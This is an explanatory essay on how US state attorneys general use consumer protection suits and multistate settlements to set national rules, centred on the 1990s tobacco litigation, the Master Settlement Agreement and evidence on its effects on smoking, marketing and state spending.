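# How state attorneys general have shaped national technology rules, from tobacco to AI chatbots

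## What can state attorneys general do to a company, and how do they act together?

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who advises state agencies, represents the state in court and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Since the late 1970s, attorneys general have often brought such suits together, and a few of their campaigns, most famously the one against cigarette makers in the 1990s, ended in rules that companies follow nationwide. Attorneys general have since used similar methods on data breaches, opioid painkillers and social media, and are now turning to the psychological harm that AI chatbots may do to users.

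Here, a "national standard" means a rule that in practice covers most of a product's US users or sales, whatever its legal source. A federal rule is an act of Congress or a federal agency's regulation, and it binds every firm it covers. Attorneys general can create a national standard themselves by settling with enough of an industry. They can't create a federal rule, so to get one they have to persuade Congress or an agency, or sue the agency.

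Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses by secret ballot, and Tennessee's Supreme Court makes the appointment there. An elected attorney general does not owe the job to the governor and may belong to the other party. Many also hope to win higher office. Provost (2003), in *State Attorneys General, Entrepreneurship, and Consumer Protection in the New Federalism*, describes them as political entrepreneurs who look for market failures to correct, partly because the job is so often a stepping stone.

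### The legal tools

An attorney general can send a company a civil investigative demand before filing any lawsuit. Like a subpoena, it compels the company to hand over documents or other information, and for many companies it is the first sign of trouble. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a set of law-school readings, lists this power among those that most civil litigants lack.

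If a lawsuit follows, it usually rests on a state consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, known as a UDAP law. Every state and the District of Columbia lets its attorney general enforce one. The wording is broad, so an attorney general can apply it to a product that did not exist when the legislature passed the law. The burden of proof can also be lighter than a private plaintiff's. In California, the state must show that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer believed them. Under Texas's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.47*, for example, the state can ask a judge to order the company to stop, to return money to consumers and to pay a penalty for each violation. The case can go ahead even if the company stops the practice after a warning.

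Public nuisance is an older idea. It means an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safe roads or clean water. A court can order whoever caused the interference to end it or pay for the repair. New Mexico used both tools against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and a judge then ruled that its platforms were a public nuisance. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million for young people's mental health and ordered five years of supervised changes to the platforms. Courts in some other states have interpreted public nuisance much more narrowly.

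An attorney general can also sue as *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", to protect the health and economic well-being of the state's residents in general. The state sues in its own name and does not need to sign up individual victims. Congress also lets states enforce certain federal laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the 1998 law on collecting data from children under 13. NAAG explains that a state can sue in federal court on behalf of its residents if it believes a website has broken that law. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, gives states similar authority over financial firms.

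### The penalty arithmetic

Texas's maximum is $10,000 per violation. Suppose a company makes one misleading safety claim to a million users in the state, and suppose that each user counts as one violation. The maximum penalty is then

1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion,

and that is one claim in one state. A company facing forty attorneys general has to do the sum forty times.

Courts rarely award anything close to the maximum penalty for every alleged violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the maximum was $5,000 per violation. The state started from 208,000 monthly teenage users, a figure it said Meta had supplied, and sought roughly $2 billion, Quartz reported. One violation per teenager would come to only $1.04 billion, so the state seems to have counted two, one for each provision it accused Meta of breaking. The jury applied the full $5,000 but found only 37,500 violations of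 each provision, or 75,000 in all, for a total of $375 million. One juror, Linda Payton, described the number of teenagers as a compromise, according to The Durango Herald. Meta's shares were up 5% in early trading after the verdict.

Some of the shrinkage comes from the statutes. The $10,000 in Texas is a maximum, and whoever sets the penalty must weigh the seriousness of the violation, the amount needed to deter another, and the economic effect on the defendant. More of the shrinkage comes from the difficulty of defining a single violation. In 1979, a California appeals court refused to count a real estate agent's misleading newspaper advertisements as one violation per copy printed. The circulation of the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion, which the court thought would violate the agent's right to due process.

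The state also has to prove the violations it counts. California won about $344 million from Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive leaflet, brochure or sales conversation. An appeals court cut about $42 million because the state had not shown what the sales representatives said in those conversations. The original sum was less than 1% of the parent company's net worth.

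So the full product is a poor forecast of what a company will pay, but it still matters in negotiation because the company's lawyers cannot promise the board that a jury will choose the small count. When Johnson & Johnson challenged the mesh penalty, it argued that the mere threat of such sums forces companies to settle. According to NAAG, California replied that $1,250 per violation was hardly extravagant.

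### How a multistate action runs

A multistate action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that two or more attorneys general pursue together against the same company. It usually starts among their staff. According to Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), an advice article for companies facing these investigations, assistant attorneys general talk on weekly calls and at conferences, and identify a target from a run of complaints, a whistleblower or a news story. Sometimes one state starts alone, finds that the practice is nationwide and invites the others to join.

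States often invite other states to join a case because they lack staff. In a fictional teaching case by Peter Brann in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, New Hampshire's two-person consumer division has obtained a damning email from a giant retailer but lacks the resources to read the rest of the documents. Other states volunteer for the executive committee, the small group that runs the case. Connecticut joins because its staff often do this work. Ohio, the retailer's home state, sends an official who hopes there will be no "witch-hunt". Arizona may just want the legal fees that committee members receive. Brann evidently expects future government lawyers to meet this mixture of motives.

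The states then collect documents and work out which laws the company may have broken. They may already have a good idea before they send the formal demand, from reading complaints and sending staff to pose as customers. The company responds with meetings and written arguments, and the two sides test each other's case. This can take years. Officials from Illinois and Tennessee explained some of the reasons at a 2022 NAAG meeting, which the law firm Kelley Drye described in *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*. State laws differ, confidentiality agreements take time to negotiate, and the states disagree among themselves as well as with the company. Any state can leave at any time.

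If the talks succeed, the company may sign a written assurance that it will change its conduct, or it may accept a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. A company that breaks a consent judgment risks punishment for contempt of court. That threat matters because the ordinary penalties can be small. Texas, for example, caps the fine for violating a consumer protection injunction at $50,000, though the state can return to court over later violations. Each attorney general acts for a separate sovereign and typically files in that state's own courts, so a settlement with forty of them normally consists of forty agreements, with the terms coordinated in advance.

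In return, each state gives a release, a promise not to sue again over the conduct that the settlement covers. Defendants usually want every state to sign, because a release from forty states leaves them exposed in the other ten. The states must also divide the money. Mondaq reported that panelists at another NAAG conference worried that executive committees sometimes choose a division that is unfair to the rest of the group. After the settlement, the company may have to report on its compliance for years, sometimes to an outside monitor.

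### NAAG and the outside lawyers

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) supports multistate cases but does not sue anyone or become a party to settlements. Its members are the 56 attorneys general of the states, the territories and the District of Columbia. It arranges conference lines and keeps contact lists for the staff groups where multistate cases often begin, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*. It also holds money from past settlements, which committees of attorneys general grant to states for investigations. One such fund began with $15 million from a national mortgage settlement and pays for things like document review. At least 36 attorneys general from both parties must approve before NAAG endorses a bill in Congress. Some members had withdrawn from the association by the end of 2022, and it then began to alternate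 its presidency between the parties.

A state without the staff for a big case can hire a private law firm on a contingency fee, which means the firm gets a share of what the state wins and nothing if the state loses. This lets a small office take on a large company at little risk to the taxpayer. It also gives a private firm a financial stake in how the state uses its power, and Johnson & Johnson argued that hired firms, rather than real consumer complaints, were behind some of the suits. Several legislatures have tightened the rules. In 2023 Indiana barred its attorney general from collecting contingency fees when using outside counsel, MultiState notes, and other states require legislative oversight of large contracts. States can also win large settlements without contingency lawyers, as they did when they sued the credit rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's after the 2008 financial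 crisis and settled for over $2 billion.

### How common these actions are, and why states join

The best counts come from Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University who compiled NAAG's published database of multistate settlements, which covers the early 1980s to the present. A history on NAAG's website begins slightly earlier, with a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, followed by actions over food companies' health claims and car rental charges. By about 2020 the states were concluding 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year. Philip Mattera and Anthony Kay Baggaley, who drew largely on Nolette's data, counted 644 cases against companies over roughly two decades, worth more than $100 billion. A statistical study of the years 1989 to 2002 covered 172 lawsuits, about a dozen a year. The number of cases has probably grown, but the two counts may not use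 the same rules, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

These figures leave out suits against the federal government, which have also multiplied. According to Farnsworth and Linford's *Judicial Federalism*, states brought 160 multistate suits against the first Trump administration. Such suits mostly split the attorneys general by party, unlike most suits against companies.

Nolette, whose book *Federalism on Trial* (2015) is about how attorneys general make national policy, argues in Law & Liberty's *Commandeering Federalism* that the difference comes from incentives. A governor who turns down federal money can at least say that the state has avoided the conditions attached to it, but an attorney general avoids nothing by rejecting a settlement, because the company will change its conduct anyway and the other states will take the money. Republicans can present the case as law and order,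 and Democrats can present it as justice for consumers. Nolette thinks the result is bad for federalism, but the explanation doesn't depend on that view.

Statistical work supports this. In the study of 172 lawsuits, attorneys general were more likely to join when consumer interests were strong, the misconduct was severe and the expected settlement was large. *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* adds that liberal states with the resources to investigate tend to start cases, while the rest decide later whether to join. A long list of signatories is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because joining late requires little of a state.

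### Four routes to a nationwide rule

The most direct way for state attorneys general to set national rules is a settlement that covers most of an industry. The 1998 tobacco agreement, which 46 states signed, is the model. In 2012, the states and federal agencies reached a similar $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers. It set new rules for foreclosures and, as Nolette points out, included housing policies that Congress had considered and rejected. A company outside such a settlement isn't bound by it, so this approach works best where a few firms hold most of the market.

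A single company may also apply a settlement's terms everywhere. After the credit bureau Equifax lost the data of nearly 150 million people in 2017, it settled with fifty attorneys general and agreed to change its security procedures nationwide. Running one security system is easier than running several. Software, however, can treat users differently by location. New Mexico's order calls for age verification for New Mexico users, and Meta could in principle confine that change to the state. Nolette's broader claim that the terms bind a company equally whether ten states sign or fifty therefore holds for something like a central database, but is too strong as a general rule.

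Legislatures can copy the terms into statutes, which then bind every firm doing business in the state, including those never sued. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is trying this now. The judge in the Meta case did not require the strictest form of age verification and left that choice to the legislature, so Torrez's department has proposed a bill and offered the case to other states as a model. If enough large states passed similar laws, they would amount to a national standard, though companies would still have to track the differences.

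Only Congress or a federal agency can turn the terms into a federal rule. Attorneys general press for one by writing joint letters, as when 54 of them urged Congress to pass the TRACED Act against illegal robocalls. They can also go to court, as several did to make the Environmental Protection Agency regulate greenhouse gases, winning in the Supreme Court in 2007. But a federal rule can extend state law or displace it, and attorneys general who ask Congress to act cannot control which it does.

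## How did the tobacco lawsuits become national rules?

At the start of the 1990s, smokers had been suing American cigarette makers for decades, but the companies had never had to pay damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat* (1996). The companies' lawyers argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke anyway, a defense called assumption of risk. Juries mostly agreed. When a jury didn't, the companies had the money to keep appealing, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Congress had required health warnings on packs and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, but no federal agency regulated cigarettes themselves.

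### Mississippi sues for its own losses

On May 23, 1994, Mississippi Attorney General Mike Moore sued thirteen tobacco companies over what smoking had cost the state. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people, was paying to treat many sick smokers, and Mississippi had to cover part of the bill. "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes," Moore told the Los Angeles Times, but it was spending about $100 million a year on residents who had.

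Assumption of risk is a defense against the person who took the risk. The state had taken no risk, and the law required it to pay for its Medicaid patients' care regardless of their choices. Moore's main claim was therefore unjust enrichment, meaning that one party has kept a gain while another has borne the cost. Governing's profile *Mike Moore* describes this as an end-run around the personal responsibility argument. Moore also pleaded public nuisance, according to SourceWatch's *Mike Moore*.

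The theory had weaknesses. The state lost money only because individual smokers fell ill, and courts are often reluctant to let one party sue over an injury to another. An Indiana judge later dismissed that state's suit for this reason, calling the injuries "derivative and too remote". The companies could also argue that smokers saved the state money, since they paid tobacco taxes and often died before they needed years of care in old age.

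Moore and Richard Scruggs, a private lawyer who worked with him on the case, chose the court carefully. *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, by the political scientist Martha Derthick (2001), describes how Scruggs commissioned a poll in four Mississippi counties and learned that a jury would probably side with the companies. He asked the pollster to exclude everyone who was hostile to all lawsuits, but the result was the same. So they filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury.

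That choice may have mattered as much as the legal theory. The judge refused to move the case to an ordinary court. In the spring of 1997 he ruled that the companies could not argue that the state had gained from tobacco taxes or early deaths, and he later rejected a final request for a jury. Derthick thinks the ruling on taxes and deaths left the industry essentially defenseless. Mississippi's governor, Kirk Fordice, also tried to stop the suit, arguing that Medicaid belonged to his office and that the attorney general was his lawyer. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in March 1997, and tobacco stocks plunged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms*.

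### The other states follow

Florida changed its law to make such a case easier to win. In the last week of its 1994 session, the legislature passed an amendment, without debate, that barred the companies from using assumption of risk and their other usual defenses when the state sued over Medicaid costs. The amendment also let the state prove its losses with statistics, without identifying individual patients or showing which cigarettes had made them ill. The governor then ordered that the law apply only to the tobacco industry and sellers of illegal drugs.

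By July 1994, attorneys general in six more states had lawyers looking at similar suits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More States Plan to Sue For Costs Of Smoking*. Moore flew around the country encouraging them. The first ten to file were all Democrats, and no Republican joined for more than two years. By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi.

The tobacco companies had always defended these cases together until March 1996, when Liggett settled with five states. Liggett was the smallest of the major manufacturers and financially weak, so it had more to fear from a single large verdict. A year later it settled with many more states, admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to hand over internal documents, including some about its dealings with the other companies.

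Other industry papers had already leaked or come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other its relevant documents. In a 1963 paper, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. Papers like these supported claims of fraud and consumer deception. They also weakened the assumption of risk defense, because it is hard to argue that smokers accepted a risk the seller was denying.

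Mississippi settled in July 1997 for $3.6 billion, and Florida followed in August for $11.3 billion. Texas settled in January 1998 for about $15 billion, and Minnesota in May for about $6 billion. No state's case reached a jury verdict. The early settlements included a parity clause, which let the first states share in any better deal that a later state obtained. Minnesota's terms were better, so Mississippi's total rose to $4.1 billion, according to Truth Initiative's *Mike Moore*.

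The companies covered the cost of settling by raising cigarette prices across the country. Smokers in Ohio were helping to pay Mississippi, while Ohio's treasury got nothing. Derthick considers this the main reason the remaining states settled, since refusing would not lower cigarette prices in their own states.

### The 1997 proposal and the McCain bill

The companies and the attorneys general had both wanted a single national deal, and they announced one on June 20, 1997, shortly before Mississippi settled. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They would stop using billboards and vending machines, and would drop human and cartoon figures from their advertising, including the Marlboro Man and Joe Camel. They would also pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall on schedule. In return, they would face no more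 class actions and no punitive damages for past conduct, and an annual cap would limit their payments in other private cases.

The attorneys general could not deliver their side of this bargain without Congress. A state can release its own claims but not those of individual smokers, and only Congress could override the laws that let smokers sue or resolve the dispute over the FDA's authority to regulate tobacco. When Mississippi settled two weeks later, Bill Novelli, speaking for the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called the settlement a step forward but said that only a federally mandated policy could go further (*Settlement in the Case of Moore v. The American Tobacco Company*, 1997).

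Congress did not have to pass the deal as written, and Senator John McCain, who managed the legislation, toughened it to satisfy health advocates, including David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner. The bill ended up costing the companies more and protecting them less than the deal would have. In April 1998 the companies withdrew their support and started a large advertising campaign against it. Voters were not pushing hard for the bill either. In one poll that Derthick cites from that spring, only 28% wanted to force a settlement on the companies. On June 17, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died.

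I would not call this simply a victory for tobacco lobbying.

The companies had offered to pay money and accept regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The Senate kept the payments and regulation but removed most of the protection, so the companies had little reason to support the bill and still had enough allies to block it.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

The two sides went back to private talks, with nine attorneys general negotiating for the states. The states' position was weaker than the four early settlements suggested. Judges had thrown out Indiana's and Idaho's cases and the Medicaid part of Washington's. Massachusetts, Maryland and a few others had strong cases and felt little pressure to settle, but most of the 46 states that had not yet settled had a weak case or none. Six, including the tobacco states of North Carolina, Kentucky and Virginia, had never sued.

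Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard on November 23, 1998. These four companies and the smaller firms that joined early sold about 99% of the country's cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2020). Because the other four states had already reached their own settlements, the companies now had obligations in every state. These obligations amounted to a national standard, but they bound only the companies that signed.

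The tobacco companies' payments to the states have no end date. *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), R.J. Reynolds' online copy of the settlement, sets annual payments that start at $4.5 billion in 2000 and rise to $9 billion from 2018, on top of five initial payments of roughly $2.5 billion each. Each company's share depends on how many cigarettes it ships. The amounts go up with inflation and down when sales fall. Before those adjustments, the total came to about $206 billion over the first 25 years.

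The conduct terms set very specific limits on what the companies may do. The companies cannot target anyone under 18, advertise on billboards or buses, pay for cigarettes to appear in films, or sell clothing with a brand name on it. They can hand out free samples only where no minors are present. The ban on cartoons covers animals with human traits, characters with X-ray vision, and Joe Camel by name. It exempts drawings already on the packs, so the plainer camel on the Camel pack survived. Each company may sponsor one event a year under a brand name, but not a concert. Brown & Williamson evidently bargained for an exception, because the text lets it choose between its Kool jazz festival and its GPC country music festival.

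Other terms deal with research and politics. The industry had to close three organizations, including the Tobacco Institute, its lobbying group, and post millions of pages of internal documents online until 2010. The companies may not conspire to suppress research on smoking and health, or lobby against certain state laws to reduce youth smoking. They also may not support a bill in Congress that would reduce a state's rights under the agreement. The states had evidently thought about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In one concession, they agreed that if Congress passed a tobacco law by November 2002 that sent company payments to the states, the companies could subtract those payments from what they owed.

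The agreement also created a national foundation, now known as Truth Initiative, to run campaigns against youth smoking. The companies gave it $25 million a year for ten years, plus about $1.45 billion over the first five years for public education. Further payments of $300 million a year would follow only if the signers held at least 99.05% of the market. The foundation may not lobby or use the education money to vilify any person or company.

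The 1998 settlement left out the terms that only Congress could provide. Compared with the 1997 proposal, the states lost FDA regulation, the penalties for missing youth-smoking targets and the ban on human figures in advertising, while the companies lost protection from private lawsuits. Including the four early settlements, the payments came to about $246 billion, a third less than the companies had offered a year earlier.

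### Reaching the companies that had not signed

The payments added to the cost of every pack the signing companies sold, so a company that stayed out could undercut them. If enough smokers had switched, the advertising limits would have covered less of the market. The agreement dealt with this partly by making it cheap to join. A small manufacturer that signed within 60 days paid nothing unless its market share rose above its 1998 level or 125% of its 1997 level, whichever was higher. One that joined later had to pay on all its sales, including those made since 1998. More than fifty companies have joined, according to the Arbitration Panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023), a ruling by three former federal judges in a dispute over the payments.

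For companies that still refused, the agreement worked through the states. If the signers lose market share to outsiders, their payments to the states can fall. The formula starts with their combined share in 1997 and ignores the first two percentage points of any loss. It then multiplies the rest by three. Suppose the signers held 98% of the market in 1997 and 91% last year. They have lost 7 points, so the cut is

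(7 − 2) × 3 = 15%.

That would be $900 million on payments of $6 billion. The cut is three times the loss, after the two-point allowance, until that loss reaches 16⅔ points and the cut reaches 50%. Beyond that, the cut grows more slowly, reaching 100% only if the signers have no market left. The cut applies only if a firm of economists finds that the agreement was a significant factor in the loss, and it does not apply if the early signers ship more cigarettes than they did in 1997.

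A state can escape the cut caused by outsiders' cheap cigarettes if it passes a law that removes their cost advantage and enforces it diligently. Its share of the cut then falls on the states that did not. For example, a state due 2% of the $6 billion would normally receive $120 million. If every state has failed to enforce such a law, this one loses 15% of its money, or $18 million. If it is the only one to fail, it bears the cut for every state. That cut is 15% of the $6 billion, or $900 million, but a state can lose no more than it was due, so it loses all $120 million. No legislature would want to be the last to act, and every settling state passed the law.

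The agreement came with a model law for state legislatures to copy. The Arizona Legislature's *Tobacco product manufacturers escrow accounts; model statute* requires a manufacturer to either join the settlement or put money in escrow for each cigarette it sells in the state. The deposit was about 21 cents a pack in 2000 and has been about 38 cents since 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The company earns the interest and gets the deposit back after 25 years, unless the state wins or settles a claim against it first. A company that knowingly fails to make a deposit can owe a penalty of up to three times the missing amount. After a second knowing violation, a court must ban its sales in the state for up to two years.

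The escrow laws equalized costs between companies that signed the settlement and those that didn't, but they didn't bind non-signers to its advertising rules. A non-signer that paid into escrow could still put a cartoon on its packs without violating the settlement. The advertising rules remained a national standard because the signers kept most of the market, which the escrow laws helped them do.

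Some outsiders found ways around the laws. A company could sell in a state for as long as 15 months before its first deposit was due, then leave and start again in another state. Many manufacturers were abroad and hard to sue. The model law also let a company reclaim most of its deposit if it concentrated its sales in a few states, because each state could keep only the amount matching its share of the national settlement. In a state with a 2% share, the company could get back roughly 98%. By 2005 most states had closed this loophole and begun publishing lists of the brands stores could legally sell.

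The system also survived an antitrust challenge. A smoker argued that the agreement and the state laws amounted to illegal price fixing, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim, as FindLaw's *Sanders v. Brown* (2007) summarizes. Disputes over enforcement have lasted much longer. In 2023, the Arbitration Panel was still deciding whether Maryland had been diligent enough in 2005, partly because the agreement never defines "diligently enforced".

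### The separate path to a federal law

Federal regulation began with the FDA. In February 1994, three months before Mississippi sued, FDA Commissioner David Kessler announced that the agency might regulate cigarettes as drugs. Its final rule, in August 1996, treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18, required stores to check photo identification and restricted advertising that young people were likely to see.

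The companies sued, and in April 1997 a federal judge in North Carolina upheld the FDA's authority over tobacco but not its advertising limits. Two months later the companies accepted FDA regulation in their proposal to Congress, so the states' lawsuits were not the only pressure on them. An appeals court ruled against the FDA in August 1998, and the settlement that November did not include FDA regulation. The timing suggests that the companies no longer saw much need to accept it.

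The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), by five votes to four. The FDA must keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, and it had found cigarettes dangerous. The majority reasoned that if the ordinary drug law applied to cigarettes, the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that all assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress had never meant to give the FDA power over tobacco, so the agency could regulate it only if Congress passed a new law.

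Philip Morris began supporting FDA regulation in the early 2000s, while its main rivals opposed it. The company said it wanted clear and predictable rules. Advertising limits also do less harm to a brand everyone already knows, and the company's Marlboro brand had about 40% of the market. Competitors called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Even with the largest manufacturer's support, the bill took years to pass. The Senate approved a version in 2004, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it. The House passed another in 2008 under threat of a presidential veto. In June 2009, with a new president and larger Democratic majorities, the Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by 79 votes to 17.

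The Act gave the FDA authority over how companies make and market tobacco products, and required the agency to reissue its 1996 rule with few changes. It banned candy and fruit flavors in cigarettes, but not menthol. The FDA may order manufacturers to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and it may not ban cigarettes altogether. States can still restrict sales more tightly than federal law does, but cannot set their own standards for what goes into a cigarette. The Act applies to every manufacturer, including those that had put money in escrow instead of joining the settlement.

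How much of this did the attorneys general cause? The third edition of Derthick's *Up in Smoke* (2012) treats the Act as a return to "ordinary politics", in which parties and interest groups slowly worked out a compromise. The history mostly supports this view. The FDA's campaign began before the first state lawsuit, the Act came more than ten years after the last settlement, and much of the Act's content came from the FDA's rule. The decision that sent the matter back to Congress came from a case the companies had brought against the FDA.

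Still, the state lawsuits probably helped. They uncovered documents that made the industry harder to defend in Congress, and they led the largest companies to accept FDA regulation in writing for the first time. Philip Morris might have reached the same position without them, but it would have had less reason to. But the 1998 settlement may have delayed a federal law. In 1997 the companies were willing to accept regulation in exchange for relief from lawsuits, and once they had settled with the states, Congress had less relief to offer them. On balance, the attorneys general made the Act more likely but were not its main cause, while the national standard of 1998 would not have existed without them.

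## Did the tobacco settlement work, and was a lawsuit a legitimate way to make rules?

On the day the states signed the settlement, cigarette makers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. By 2000, consumer prices for cigarettes had risen 60%, compared with 6% for consumer prices overall, and Americans were smoking about 430 billion cigarettes a year, down 7.5% from 1998. But *Trends in the Cigarette Industry After the Master Settlement Agreement*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (Capehart 2001), notes that sales also fell for other reasons. The federal cigarette tax rose by ten cents in January 2000, more places restricted smoking, and consumption had already been falling for years.

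### Prices and smoking

A rough calculation gives an idea of what the price rise alone should have done. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put the cost of all the state settlements at about 40 cents a pack. The average pack had cost $2.175 before, so that is an increase of 18.4%. Most studies find that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette sales by 4% to 7%, which implies a fall of between

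18.4% × 0.4 ≈ 7% and 18.4% × 0.7 ≈ 13%.

This is a prediction, and it assumes that the companies passed on exactly what the settlement cost them.

Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, used a national sample from 1990 to 2002 to model the decision to smoke. They estimated that by 2002 the settlements had cut smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and people over 65, and by 5% among everyone in between. A 13% cut would take a smoking rate of 30% down to about 26%. Most of the effect came through prices, though other policies seemed to matter for younger smokers.

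The settlement's effect on smoking is hard to isolate because every state had settled by the end of 1998, which left no states without a settlement for comparison. Any other nationwide change in the same years could look like an effect of the settlement.

State taxes are the obvious candidate. The average state cigarette tax rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002, according to *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006). A working paper by the same economists, *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, examined whether the lawsuits had caused some of that increase. It used beer taxes as a comparison, because the states had not sued the brewers, and concluded that the litigation had added about ten cents a pack to state cigarette taxes. The comparison accounts for anything that raises both taxes, such as a budget crisis, but not for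 growing hostility to smoking, which could have produced both the lawsuits and the cigarette taxes.

The result for older people is also open to question. *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found that smokers over 50 barely responded to higher prices. That study measured how much smokers smoked, while Sloan and Trogdon measured whether people smoked at all. Both findings can be right if some older smokers quit and the rest smoked as much as before. An effect of about 5% to 13% still seems reasonable.

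### The "truth" campaign

The settlement created a foundation, which launched a national advertising campaign called "truth" in February 2000. Its ads attacked the tobacco companies and avoided telling teenagers what to do. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a single day's deaths from tobacco.

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking*, used an annual survey of about 50,000 students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades. The share who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The campaign advertised on cable channels, which reached more homes in some television markets than in others, so the researchers could check whether fewer students smoked where more of the ads had run. They did. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website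 that rates prevention programs, reports the estimate behind the study's headline figure: without the campaign, 19.6% of students would have been smoking in 2002. The campaign's share of the decline was therefore

(19.6 − 18.0) ÷ (25.3 − 18.0) ≈ 22%,

or roughly 300,000 young smokers.

This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because a national trend affects every television market. The researchers also controlled for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco programs, so a local tax increase shouldn't show up as an effect of the ads. They couldn't rule out that places with a lot of cable television differed in some other way, such as stricter enforcement against shops that sold to minors. In *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, an appendix to a National Academies report, Slater finds the study persuasive but notes that the evaluators had close ties to the campaign.

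The effect of anti-tobacco ads may not have lasted. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which used data from 2002 to 2017, found no sign that seeing the ads in twelfth grade made people less likely to have started smoking by 19 or 20. Florida had run the original "truth" campaign with its own settlement money. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) reported that after the state ended the campaign, smoking among older teenagers had risen by the second follow-up survey, in 2006. That study had no comparison state, but its results fit the idea that the ads work only while they are running.

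### Magazine advertising

Tobacco companies' spending on billboards and bus posters fell sharply after the settlement banned those ads. The companies could still advertise in magazines as long as they didn't target people under 18.

Charles King of Harvard Business School and Michael Siegel of Boston University tracked ads for 15 cigarette brands in 38 magazines from 1995 to 2000. They published the results in a 2001 article, which King (2002) summarized for a Senate subcommittee. Spending on these ads rose by 33% in 1999, the first year after the settlement. In 2000, ads for 11 of the 15 brands still reached more than two-thirds of Americans aged 12 to 17. Ads for Marlboro, Newport and Camel, the three most popular brands among young smokers, reached over 80%.

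"Reach" here means that a young person had at least one chance to see an ad, so the study doesn't show how many young people saw one or started smoking because of it. Taxes are less of a problem for this study because it measured advertising, not smoking. But it had no comparison group either, and youth exposure might have been even higher without the settlement. Magazines also made up only 4.6% of the industry's marketing budget.

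*Cigarette advertising in magazines*, by Hamilton, Turner-Bowker and colleagues, adjusted for seasonal and long-term trends and found much the same. Spending in magazines with many young readers rose sharply after the settlement. It fell sharply only after publicity in May 2000 about the increase embarrassed the companies. In June, Philip Morris announced that it would stop advertising in such magazines, but R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard had hardly changed their advertising by the end of the year. So the specific bans worked, but the general promise not to target young people had little effect until the spending figures were published.

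The companies also increased their spending on price promotions for retailers and customers from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, in constant dollars, according to Viscusi and Hersch. These discounts must have offset some of the price increase.

### Where the money went

The agreement did not say how states should spend the payments. Congress asked its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to find out how they did. Shames (2007), in *Tobacco Settlement*, gave senators the totals for the 46 states for fiscal years 2000 to 2005:

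| Use | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 16.8 | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | 12.8 | 22.9% |
| Not yet allocated | 6.6 | 11.9% |
| General purposes | 4.0 | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | 3.4 | 6.0% |
| Education | 3.1 | 5.5% |
| Debt service on tobacco bonds | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| Tobacco regions and growers | 2.0 | 3.6% |
| Tobacco control | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| Social services, reserves and tax cuts | 2.4 | 4.3% |

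The states gave slightly more of the settlement money to tobacco growers and their regions than to anti-smoking programs. Kentucky set aside half its share for economic aid to tobacco farmers.

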